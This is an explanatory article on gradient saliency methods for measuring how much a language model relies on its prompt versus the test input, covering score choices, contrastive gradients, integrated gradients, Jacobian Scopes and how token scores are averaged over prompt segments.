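# Gradient saliency as a measure of how much a language model relies on its prompt and on the test input

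## What the method asks and where it came from

Gradient saliency is a family of techniques for estimating how much each part of an input matters to a neural network's output. Researchers developed it for image classifiers in the early 2010s and later applied it to text. In a language model, it scores each piece of text by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes there. Researchers can then compare the user's instructions with the item the model has to judge by averaging the scores over each.

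Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2024), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, made that comparison on several tasks, one of which asks whether an English sentence is grammatical. A prompt for this task begins "SENTENCE: I'm glad I saw anybody." and continues "QUESTION: Is this (0) unacceptable, or (1) acceptable? ANSWER:". The model has to supply the digit, and the correct one is 0, since "anybody" can't normally be the object of a plain affirmative clause. A model might output 0 because of the word "anybody". But it might also do so because it favors whichever option comes first in the question, or because most of the solved examples earlier in the prompt ended in 0, and then it would probably output 0 for a grammatical sentence too. We can't tell from the digit alone which part of the text led the model to choose it.

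### The parts of a prompt

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. GPT-JT-6B, one of the models in the study, receives "SENTENCE" as three tokens ("S", "ENT", "ENCE") and "QUESTION" and "ANSWER" as two each. These three layout words add up to seven tokens, about as many as the sentence being judged.

The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings pass through the model's layers, and the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which is a raw score for that token as the next one. It then converts the logits into probabilities. The predicted label is the option the model gives, here "0" or "1". Lu and colleagues numbered the answer options to control the output format. This is also convenient for saliency, because with a one-digit answer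 there is only one logit to explain.

The models pick up the task by in-context learning, without having been trained on this exact layout. The user puts a few solved examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. All the experiments in the study used such examples, so a full prompt contains text in several roles.

| Role | What it does | In the grammaticality prompt |
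|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the task | "Is this … ?" |
| Options | List the permitted answers | "(0) unacceptable", "(1) acceptable" |
| Test input | The item the model must label | "I'm glad I saw anybody." |
| Field names | Mark the layout | "SENTENCE:", "QUESTION:", "ANSWER:" |
| Examples | Show solved items | Earlier sentences in the same layout, each with its digit |

A segment is a group of tokens with one role. The researcher decides where each segment starts and ends, and the choice can be doubtful, as in the table, where the options sit in the middle of the instruction. For prompts like this one, Lu and colleagues divided the instance into the test input and "prompt tokens", which are everything else, including field names. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "prompt", which includes the test input. They divided the text this way because elsewhere in the study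 they altered only the test input and counted how often the predicted label changed, a quantity they call sensitivity. For commonsense questions that came with a machine-written background fact, they used four segments: knowledge, input, option and prompt.

### Gradients with respect to the input

The gradient at a token is a list of slopes, one for each number in the token's embedding. Suppose we raise one number in the embedding of "anybody" by 0.01 and leave everything else unchanged. If the logit for "0" goes up by 0.03, the slope for that number is about 3. If the logit hardly changes, the slope is near zero. We can compute these slopes directly with calculus, without changing each number in turn.

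Gradients in machine learning are most familiar from training, where the program holds the input fixed, computes how an error measure would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The output depends on the input as well as the weights, so the same calculus works for either. A saliency method holds the trained weights fixed and computes gradients with respect to the input embeddings. It uses the usual algorithm, backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the output, and one backward pass covers every token in the text. The pass starts from the model's prediction rather than the training error, as *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) explains, so the method doesn't need the correct answer.

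The method uses embeddings because tokens are discrete. No word lies one hundredth of the way from "anybody" to "somebody", but a vector can move by any amount. A drawback is that the nudged vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the slope describes the model's response to an input that no user could type. A saliency score then combines the slopes at a token into one number, for instance by adding up their absolute values.

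Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights. Lu and colleagues measured the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on many of their prompts, but computed saliency scores only for four smaller models with public weights: GPT-JT-6B, GPT-J-6B, Flan-T5-770M and T5-770M.

### Saliency and attention weights

Attention weights seem like a natural measure of how much a language model relies on each part of its input. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, every token position gathers information from other positions at each layer, and the attention weights set the proportions. The weights are easy to extract and add up to one, but even a small model has many sets of them. LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 32 parallel attention "heads" in each, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*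 (2026), which makes 512 sets of weights for every position.

Lu and colleagues put "focus" in quotation marks when they write that some models focus more on prompt tokens. They mean that those tokens have higher saliency scores. Saliency scores differ from attention weights, which the paper doesn't report.

From 2019 on, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mostly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither expectation held up well. The rank correlation between attention and gradient scores was about 0.4 on short film-review sentences and about 0.1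 on a newsgroup task, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. In one negative film review, the trained network put heavy attention on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output, 0.01.

They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients and acknowledge that the scores therefore left out any influence a word has through the attention itself. They also deleted words one at a time, a check that avoids this problem, and found similarly weak agreement.

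Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation result convincing but disputed the result from replacing attention weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, so setting the weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. A prediction can also have more than one explanation. They also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On a news-topic task, a network scored 0.960 with uniform attention and 0.964 with learned attention.

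They also gave attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.863 with uniform weights. It scored 0.700 with adversarial weights, which came from a second network trained to imitate the original network's predictions while attending to different words. The learned weights therefore carry information about which words are useful, though on one medical task the adversarial weights did just as well. More important for choosing between the two measures, both sides agree that attention weights and gradients often rank the words of a text differently and that one can't substitute for the other.

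*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argued that most of the attention papers aimed to find out which input tokens mattered to a prediction, which is the purpose of saliency methods. A gradient takes into account the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight comes from one step within it, by which point the vector at the position of "anybody" may already contain information from neighbouring tokens. Consistent with this argument, Jain and Wallace found that the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 on the same two tasks when the network processed each word separately before taking a weighted average.

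Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the alternative produces a list of per-token scores, which is an explanation only in a very narrow sense. They also use different terms from Lu and colleagues. They call the size of the gradient "sensitivity" and reserve "saliency" for the gradient multiplied by the embedding, because a model can be sensitive at a position even if the actual word there didn't matter much. Lu and colleagues call the size of the gradient "saliency" and use "sensitivity" for changes in the predicted label.

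A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), judged the dispute unlikely to be resolved any time soon. Most of the early evidence came from classifiers that are now obsolete, but newer work has examined attention in prompted models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests instructions not to use a certain word and adds up the attention on separate parts of the prompt, much as one might add up saliency. In cases where the model had a strong tendency to use the word anyway, the forbidden word received an average attention of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied, and "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Attention by prompt part therefore didn't distinguish failures from successes. The paper also cautions that attention weights describe routing and don't directly indicate which information the model used.

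### History: from photographs to prompts

Lu and colleagues trace their scores back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which credits a similar technique to Baehrens and colleagues (2010). Simonyan and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In this classifier, the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score at that image. Pixels with large gradients need the least change to move the class score the most.

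Saliency maps for photographs can be checked, because people can mark where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes around objects and entered a 2013 localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on object locations and their model had not. This is decent evidence that the gradients roughly located the object, though the method needed an extra colour-matching step because a map might highlight only the object's most distinctive part. Saliency for prompts can't be checked this way, because nobody can mark which words decided whether the model answered 0 or 1.

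Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the method to text by taking slopes with respect to word embeddings. For "I hate the movie", "hate" had high saliency in all three of their sentiment classifiers. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest classifier labelled the sentence very negative, even though nearly all the saliency was on the second clause. Given the second clause alone, it labelled it positive with high confidence, so the first clause had evidently driven the original label despite its low saliency. Li and colleagues attribute this to first derivatives being a rough approximation in a highly non-linear network. This is a small example from a small network, but this kind of mistake would matter when comparing two parts of a prompt.

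Li and colleagues made an early comparison of that type in the same paper. They trained a network to reproduce a sentence word by word, and saw the influence of the original sentence decrease as the output grew, while the influence of the words already produced increased.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the method to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, with the logit of the next token as the output of interest. Unlike a sentiment classifier, which picks from a handful of labels, a language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens, and grammar determines much of the choice. In "Can you stop the dog from", followed by "barking", methods of this type usually gave the top score to the last word, "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of "bark". Yin and Neubig therefore took the slope of the difference between the logits of the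 next token and an alternative. With "crying" as the alternative to "barking", the method picked out "dog", and with "walking" it picked out "stop". On a set of grammatical test sentences, these contrastive scores agreed better with the words that enforce the grammar than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores didn't always beat random numbers.

Lu and colleagues used the ordinary version of the score from this line of work, the gradient norm. They added the averaging over segments and the comparison of those averages with how often the predicted label changed. They say they turned to gradients because other researchers had linked in-context learning to an implicit form of gradient descent. The connection is loose, because gradient descent is a way of learning, and the saliency calculation is the same whether or not a model does anything like it internally. The four models that received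 saliency scores date from 2019 to 2022 and are small by current standards. In the same year as Lu and colleagues' paper, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, criticized gradient methods in general for relying on local linear approximation, the weakness Li and colleagues had encountered with the film review.

For the grammaticality prompt, the ordinary score can't show why the model chose 0 over 1, because it is computed from the logit of "0" alone. "ANSWER:" might raise the logits of both digits equally, because a digit has to come next. It would then get a high score without contributing to the choice between them. The gradient norm also has no sign, so a large value doesn't show whether a token pushes the logit up or down, which is partly why Yin and Neubig left it out of their own user study.

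## How a token gets a saliency score

To score the tokens of a prompt, a researcher first runs the model on it and picks one number from the output to explain, usually the logit of the label the model gave ("0" in the grammaticality example). Backpropagation then gives the gradient of that number with respect to each token's embedding. Each gradient is a vector of slopes, which the researcher reduces to a single score for the token.

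*Saliency*, a software documentation page from for-sight-ai, lists the same steps but allows the output to be either a logit or a probability and gives several ways to reduce the vector. Methods also differ in whether they compute the gradient once, at the actual text, or average it over altered copies. These choices can change which token gets the highest score.

### Reducing the gradient to one number

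Lu and colleagues add up the absolute values of the slopes. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $M(y \mid x)$ is the logit of the output token $y$ given the whole text $x$, then the gradient and the saliency score are

$$g(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} M(y \mid x), \qquad S(x_i) = \lVert g(x_i) \rVert_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \lvert g_j(x_i) \rvert$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding. This sum of absolute values is the L1 norm. Some researchers use the L2 norm instead, the square root of the sum of squares. A third option, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

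$$S_{GI}(x_i) = g(x_i) \cdot x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j(x_i)\, x_{i,j}$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the scores can disagree. Suppose token A has gradient (0.3, -0.5) and embedding (1, 1), and token B has gradient (0.2, 0.1) and embedding (3, 2).

| Score | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
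| L2 norm | √(0.09 + 0.25) ≈ 0.58 | √(0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 × 1 - 0.5 × 1 = -0.2 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 |

Both norms rank A first, but gradient times input ranks B first. A has steeper slopes, so a small change to its embedding can move the logit further. B has shallow slopes but a large embedding, and its slopes and embedding have the same signs, so the products add up, while A's products partly cancel.

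Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. Suppose the logit were exactly the sum of the two products, 0.6. Replacing B's embedding with zeros would lower the logit to -0.2, and replacing A's would raise it to 0.8. Gradient times input therefore estimates the effect of setting a token's embedding to zero, and its sign shows whether the token pushes the logit up or down. By this measure, B accounts for most of the logit's current value. The gradient norm measures how strongly the logit responds to a small change in any direction, whatever the embedding happens to be, and it shows that the logit is most responsive to A.

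The L1 and L2 norms can also rank two gradients differently. A gradient of (0.6, 0) has a smaller L1 norm than (0.4, 0.4), 0.6 against 0.8, but a larger L2 norm, 0.6 against about 0.57. Relative to the L1 norm, the L2 norm gives more weight to steep slopes and less to shallow ones. The L1 norm of a vector with d components can be up to √d times its L2 norm, so scores computed with different norms aren't comparable in size.

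*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) introduces the gradient norm through a linear approximation of the model, $m(X) \approx \nabla m(X) \cdot X$, where $X$ contains all the embeddings. The right-hand side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, so the approximation supports gradient times input more directly than it supports the norm, which doesn't multiply the gradient by the embedding. The approximation also assumes that the logit would be about zero if every embedding were zero, which needn't be true of a language model.

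Gradient times input can also give a low score to an input that matters. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background. If the image format represents black as 0, multiplying by the input gives every pixel of the ball a score of zero. Similarly, a token with a very short embedding vector gets a low score even if its gradient is large. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) partly defends the method for text, on the grounds that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. But a field name such as "ANSWER:" could be an exception, since its importance comes from the layout of this particular prompt.

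Different gradient methods also give significantly different values in practice, according to *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023). The paper applies the L1 norm and gradient times input, plus a contrastive version of each, to GPT-J, one of the models Lu and colleagues scored. Its main comparison came out the same way under all four scores, with the relevant words of a question scoring lower when the solved examples in the prompt spelled out their reasoning. So the choice of score changes the numbers a lot, but a comparison between prompts can still give the same result. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, offers the L2 norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients side by side, which makes it easy to check whether a result depends on the score.

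### Averaging over altered inputs

The gradient norm and gradient times input take the same amount of compute, and other methods need more runs of the model. In the table, $m$ and $n$ are numbers the researcher chooses.

| Score | What it estimates | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 norm | How strongly the output can respond to a small change in the token's embedding | 1 forward, 1 backward |
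| Gradient times input | How much the output would drop with the token's embedding at zero, if the model were linear | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Erasure | How much the output does drop with the token's embedding at zero | 1 forward, plus 1 more for each token |
| Integrated gradients | The token's part in the change from a neutral baseline to the real text | $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
| SmoothGrad | The average response over slightly noisy copies of the text | $n$ forward, $n$ backward |

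Erasure scores a token without using gradients. Yin and Neubig define the score as the model's output on the full text minus its output with that token's embedding set to zero. They note that erasure measures this change directly, while gradient methods approximate it. But scoring every token in a 500-token prompt by erasure would take 501 forward passes, one for the full prompt and one for each token.

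Integrated gradients is a compromise between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it partly because the slope at the actual text can be close to zero even for a token that mattered. The method starts from a baseline, which for text is usually a set of all-zero embeddings, and moves in a straight line to the real embeddings. It computes the gradient at points along the way, averages the slopes, and multiplies the average by the distance covered. For a single number $x_j$ in the input, with baseline value $x'_j$ and model output $F$, the score is

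$$IG_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out that the plain gradient is the slope at the end of the path, where $\alpha = 1$. A token's score is the sum of the scores for each number in its embedding, and it can be positive or negative.

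The main attraction of integrated gradients is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the baseline. Gradient times input doesn't guarantee this. For example, the function $F = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. The slopes there are 3 and 2, so gradient times input gives the two inputs scores of 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, a total of 12, because it counts their joint effect twice. Integrated gradients uses the average slopes along the straight path from the baseline (0, 0). The slopes rise steadily from zero, so their averages are half as large, and each input gets a score of 3, for the correct total of 6.

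Even with completeness, the division of credit depends on the path from the baseline to the input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the result that paths other than the straight line also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. They also discuss an alternative from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the alternative splits it equally. They concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. The same problem arises for a prompt when the model's answer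 depends jointly on a word in the sentence and a word in the instruction.

The zero baseline isn't a text that anyone could type, and the researcher has to decide which tokens to zero out. In a translation experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set everything else to zero. A researcher could similarly keep the field names in a prompt, but the scores would then account for a different change in the output.

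A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but used 100 to 1,000 for the translation network, which was highly non-linear. They recommend checking the total each time and adding points if it is off. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used only 5 points in its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Those experiments used the three most influential tokens in each direction to adjust the models' internal activations. A rough calculation may well be enough for that, but it would be riskier for working out what percentage of the output to attribute to the instructions.

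SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because slopes can fluctuate sharply over distances too small to matter. For an input $x$ and a gradient map $M_c$, the smoothed map is

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In the image experiments in "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise", noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed the saliency maps. The results were judged by eye. Embeddings have no fixed range as pixels do, so these settings don't automatically carry over to text.

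SmoothGrad can be combined with a norm in two ways. One is to average the vectors, as in the formula above, and then take the norm. *BayesGrad* (2018), a paper on networks for graph data, instead takes the norm for each noisy copy and then averages. If two copies give token A the gradients (0.3, -0.5) and (-0.3, 0.5), averaging first gives a score of 0, and taking L1 norms first gives 0.8. Averaging first shows whether the model responds in a consistent direction, while taking norms first shows how strongly it responds regardless of direction. Either way, SmoothGrad is applied on top of another score and doesn't fix that score's weaknesses. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) makes this point about SmoothGrad's sensitivity to changes in how the input is represented.

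### Choosing the output to explain

The formulas so far work for any output that is a single number. Lu and colleagues chose the logit of the label token. Other options are the log probability of the label and the difference between the logits of two labels. These choices can produce very different scores.

Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities the same, so a token such as "ANSWER:" can have a large gradient norm without contributing to the choice between two digits. A model that always picks the more likely of two labels outputs "0" when the logit for "0" minus the logit for "1" is positive. To explain why the model chose "0" over "1", we should therefore take the gradient of this difference.

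This is the contrastive method of Yin and Neubig. They call the token the model predicted the target, $y_t$, and the alternative the foil, $y_f$, and replace the ordinary gradient with

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} \big( M(y_t \mid x) - M(y_f \mid x) \big)$$

The contrastive gradient norm is the L1 norm of $g^*(x_i)$, and contrastive gradient times input is $g^*(x_i) \cdot x_i$. Here is how it might work for two tokens in the grammaticality prompt, with invented gradients and embeddings of length two:

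| Token | Gradient for "0" | Gradient for "1" | Difference | Ordinary L1 norm | Contrastive L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ANSWER" | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| "anybody" | (0.5, -0.5) | (-0.5, 0.5) | (1, -1) | 1 | 2 |

"ANSWER" has the highest ordinary score, but "anybody" has the highest contrastive score because it alone affects which digit the model predicts. In a real model, "ANSWER" would probably have some effect on the digit too.

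We can't calculate a contrastive norm from two ordinary ones. In the table, "anybody" has an ordinary norm of 1 for each label, and subtracting these would give 0 instead of 2. Someone who wants contrastive norms for a published experiment has to run the model again. This takes little extra computation, since the difference between target and foil is a single number and needs only one backward pass. Subtraction does work for gradient times input, where swapping target and foil reverses the sign. Swapping them leaves a contrastive norm unchanged, so the norm measures how much a token matters to the choice but not which label it favours.

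Yin and Neubig also found that contrastive scores usually had a larger advantage on their grammar tests when the decisive word was further from the predicted one. This is relevant to prompts, where a question and a field name often separate the test sentence from the answer. In their user study, people guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, and contrastive explanations significantly improved their guesses. But Yin and Neubig tested ordinary next-word prediction on single sentences, without solved examples or numbered labels.

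With more than two labels, the researcher has to choose a foil. For a commonsense question with five options, there are four possible contrasts for the model's answer, and different tokens might matter in each. The log probability gives a kind of average over them. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, then

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_k p_k \, (\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k)$$

The gradient of the label's log probability is a sum of contrasts between the label and every token in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. Like the contrastive gradient, it is unaffected by anything that raises all the logits equally, but it also shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the label. If "0" and "1" have all the probability between them, the gradient of log $p_0$ is the contrastive gradient multiplied by $p_1$. Suppose two prompts have the same contrastive gradient,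 but the model gives "0" a probability of 60% on the first and 99% on the second. The scores for the first prompt would be 40 times as large. This scaling doesn't change the order of tokens within a prompt, so it matters mainly for comparisons between prompts.

Log probabilities are more useful when answers are longer than one token, because the log probability of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens. Nguyen and colleagues computed token scores for the log probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one. For one-token labels, this equals the difference between the two logits. They then tested whether the signs of the scores, which an L1 norm would discard, were meaningful. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the models favor the preferred response substantially more, and removing those with the most positive scores made them favor it less.

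If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the researcher also has to choose which part of the output to use as the target. Wu and colleagues used the final answer token and treated the reasoning as part of the input. Some of the saliency then falls on the model's own reasoning, and the scores of the question words don't include the influence those words had on that reasoning.

### Jacobian Scopes

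A label's logit and the difference between two logits are both ways of measuring movement in the model's final internal vector. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, a paper first released that January, turned this into a general recipe. At the last position in the text, the model produces a hidden state $y$, a vector that it multiplies by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian $J_t$ is the table of slopes that relates every number in $y$ to every number in the embedding of token $t$. Computing the whole table would take as many backward passes as $y$ has numbers. Liu and colleagues instead choose one direction $v$ and score each token by

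$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

To a linear approximation, a token's saliency score is the largest movement in the direction $v$ that a small, fixed-length change to the token's embedding can cause. Computing the score requires one backward pass, which took 0.027 seconds in one reported example, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

Liu and colleagues propose three directions. In Semantic Scope, $v$ is the row of $W$ for a chosen token, so the score is the L2 norm of the gradient of that token's logit, which is Lu and colleagues' score with a different norm. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$. A longer $y$ makes all the logits more extreme and the probabilities more concentrated, so the score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues recommend it for forecasting series of numbers.

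Fisher Scope covers the whole probability distribution. Its $v$ is the direction in which a small movement of $y$ changes the distribution the most. To find it, Liu and colleagues compute the matrix

$$F = W^{\top} \big( \operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^{\top} \big) W$$

from the probabilities $p$, and take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. They suggest it for tasks such as translation, where many next words are acceptable and explaining the logit of just one would be arbitrary.

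For a prompt with two labels, Fisher Scope comes close to the contrastive method. If "0" and "1" have all the probability, the formula reduces to $F = p_0 p_1 (w_0 - w_1)(w_0 - w_1)^{\top}$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the rows of $W$ for the two labels. The leading eigenvector then points along $w_0 - w_1$, the direction that changes the difference between the two logits, so the scores rank the tokens exactly as the L2 norm of the contrastive gradient would. For yes-or-no tasks like the grammaticality judgement, Fisher Scope would therefore mostly be another way to study why the model preferred one label, but it doesn't require naming the foil. With five options, it would pick out the contrast to which the distribution is most sensitive.

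Liu and colleagues compared the scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each passage, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. A more negative combined result means a better choice of tokens. When LLaMA-3.2 1B predicted the last word of a passage, the combined result was -0.26 for random tokens, -1.19 for integrated gradients, -1.28 for gradient times input, -1.30 for Semantic Scope and -1.32 for both Fisher and Temperature Scope. Across the six models and two datasets, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 cases. The clearest exception was translation with Gemma-3 4B, where integrated gradients scored -1.34 and Fisher Scope -1.20.

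All the gradient methods did far better than chance in this test, and for LLaMA-3.2 1B the differences between them were small. Gradient times input and Semantic Scope, which is a plain gradient norm, each beat the other six times, so this test gives little reason to prefer either for finding important tokens. The comparison may be slightly unfair to integrated gradients, which had only 20 points per passage. The test also depends only on which tokens rank near the top, so it doesn't show whether a token with a score of 8 matters twice as much as one with a score of 4. This is a limitation when scores are averaged over parts of a prompt, because the averages depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

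## How token scores become segment scores

To compare the instructions with the test input, a researcher has to turn dozens or hundreds of token scores into one score for each segment. The researcher must decide which tokens belong to which segment and how to combine their scores. There is no standard way to do either, and each decision can change which segment scores highest.

Here is an invented prompt of 160 tokens. The token scores are gradient norms, so none of them is negative.

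| Segment | Tokens | Mean score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Examples | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Test input | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Options | 12 | 4 | 48 |

The instructions have the highest mean and the lowest sum. The examples have the lowest mean and the highest sum.

### Where the boundaries fall

Lu and colleagues treated the text that they altered to measure sensitivity as the test input. Their alterations could change punctuation as well as words (one version of a question about magazines ends in "?? !?"), so the question mark belongs to the test input, while the colon after "SENTENCE" belongs to the prompt. A few tokens may still contain characters from both the prompt and the test input. For example, one of the study's prompts puts the sentence in quotation marks after "Bob said", and some tokenizers merge a full stop and a closing quotation mark into one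 token.

Field names can matter a lot, because they are short and may have high scores. Suppose three of the eight instruction tokens in the invented prompt spell "ANSWER:" and score 9 each. They contribute 27 of the segment's total of 40, so the other five tokens, which contain the actual instruction, have a mean of 2.6, below the test input's mean of 3. A researcher who counted "ANSWER:" as part of the instructions would conclude that the model responds more to its instructions than to the test input, when most of that response is to the field name.

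Option digits raise a similar problem. In "(1) acceptable", the digit is also a token the model may have to output. A high score for the options could come from the digits or the words, and we can't tell which unless we score them separately.

Software may also add tokens that the user didn't type, such as a marker for the start of the text. The code in *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial for the open-source interpretability library Captum, skips this marker when it scores the prompt. If a marker with a score of 23 were counted as part of the invented prompt's instructions, it would raise their mean from 5 to 7. In the much longer examples segment, it would raise the mean only from 1 to about 1.2.

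For this prompt, the result depends most on whether we count the examples as prompt text. If we do, the prompt text has 140 tokens with a mean score of about 1.5, half the test input's mean. If we don't, only the instructions and options remain, 20 tokens with a mean of 4.4, well above the test input's. So the same token scores could support the claim that the model responds more to the test input than to the prompt, or the reverse.

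Lu and colleagues' diagrams of the segments show only the final item, not the solved examples before it. This suggests that they left the examples out of the averages, although the paper doesn't say.

Boundaries are harder to draw in text that a model has written. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, divided the long chains of reasoning that some models write before answering a maths problem. They started a new segment wherever a paragraph began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Using a broader list that included "But" and "Hmm" raised the average number of segments per chain from 22.5 to 33.5.

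To test whether the boundaries mattered, they used the segment scores to choose which parts of each chain to train a small model on. With the broader list, the trained model's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 51.5% when it always output its most likely token, but hardly changed when it sampled its output at random (51.7% to 51.5%). The boundaries therefore mattered in one setting, though the test measures how useful the segments are for training, not how well they explain an answer.

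### Mean, sum and length correction

Lu and colleagues use the mean. For a segment $X$ with $n$ tokens, the mean saliency score is

$$\overline{S}(X) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x_i \in X} S(x_i)$$

The segment score was introduced to compare input tokens with prompt tokens quantitatively. Dividing by $n$, the number of tokens in the segment, puts segments of different lengths on a per-token scale. Without this division, a long question would tend to score higher than a short instruction simply because it has more tokens.

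Google's Sequence Salience, a visual tool for debugging prompts, adds up the scores instead:

$$S_{\text{sum}}(X) = \sum_{x_i \in X} S(x_i)$$

The user selects part of the model's output, and the tool colours each part of the preceding text by how strongly it influenced the selection. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) say they grouped tokens because individual tokens often don't match units of meaning and a prompt can contain thousands of them. The user can group tokens into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, or define custom segments with a search pattern.

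Google's tutorial *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience* works through a prompt for recommending restaurant dishes. One of the prompt's three solved examples mistakenly recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions. Given a new customer who can't eat eggs, Gemma Instruct 2B says quiche Lorraine contains eggs but is "worth trying". At the sentence level, the instruction at the top of the prompt has the highest score for this recommendation, followed by the "Analysis" lines of the solved examples. The onion soup line scores highest among these, and the developer finds the mistake by reading on to the next line.

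Once the developer corrects the mistake, the model gives a suitable answer, but the heatmap looks largely the same. The segment scores help the developer find the right example, but they don't distinguish the faulty prompt from the corrected one.

Most segments in this prompt are single lines, so differences in length affect the sums less than they would if the user compared a line with a whole paragraph. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that summing over many tokens can make a segment look too important, and that a long segment also attracts attention because it takes up more of the screen. They report that this didn't seem to be a major problem in their case studies, partly because short segments such as punctuation marks didn't get high scores. The lack of high scores for short segments is weak evidence, since a sum that favoured long segments would have the same result.

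Suppose the token scores are L1 norms, and every number in a segment's embeddings can move by up to 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit. To a linear approximation, the logit can then rise by 0.01 times the segment's sum, which is 1.2 for the examples in the invented prompt and 0.4 for the instructions. So the sum measures how far the logit can move when the whole segment changes slightly, and the mean is the average contribution per token to that movement.

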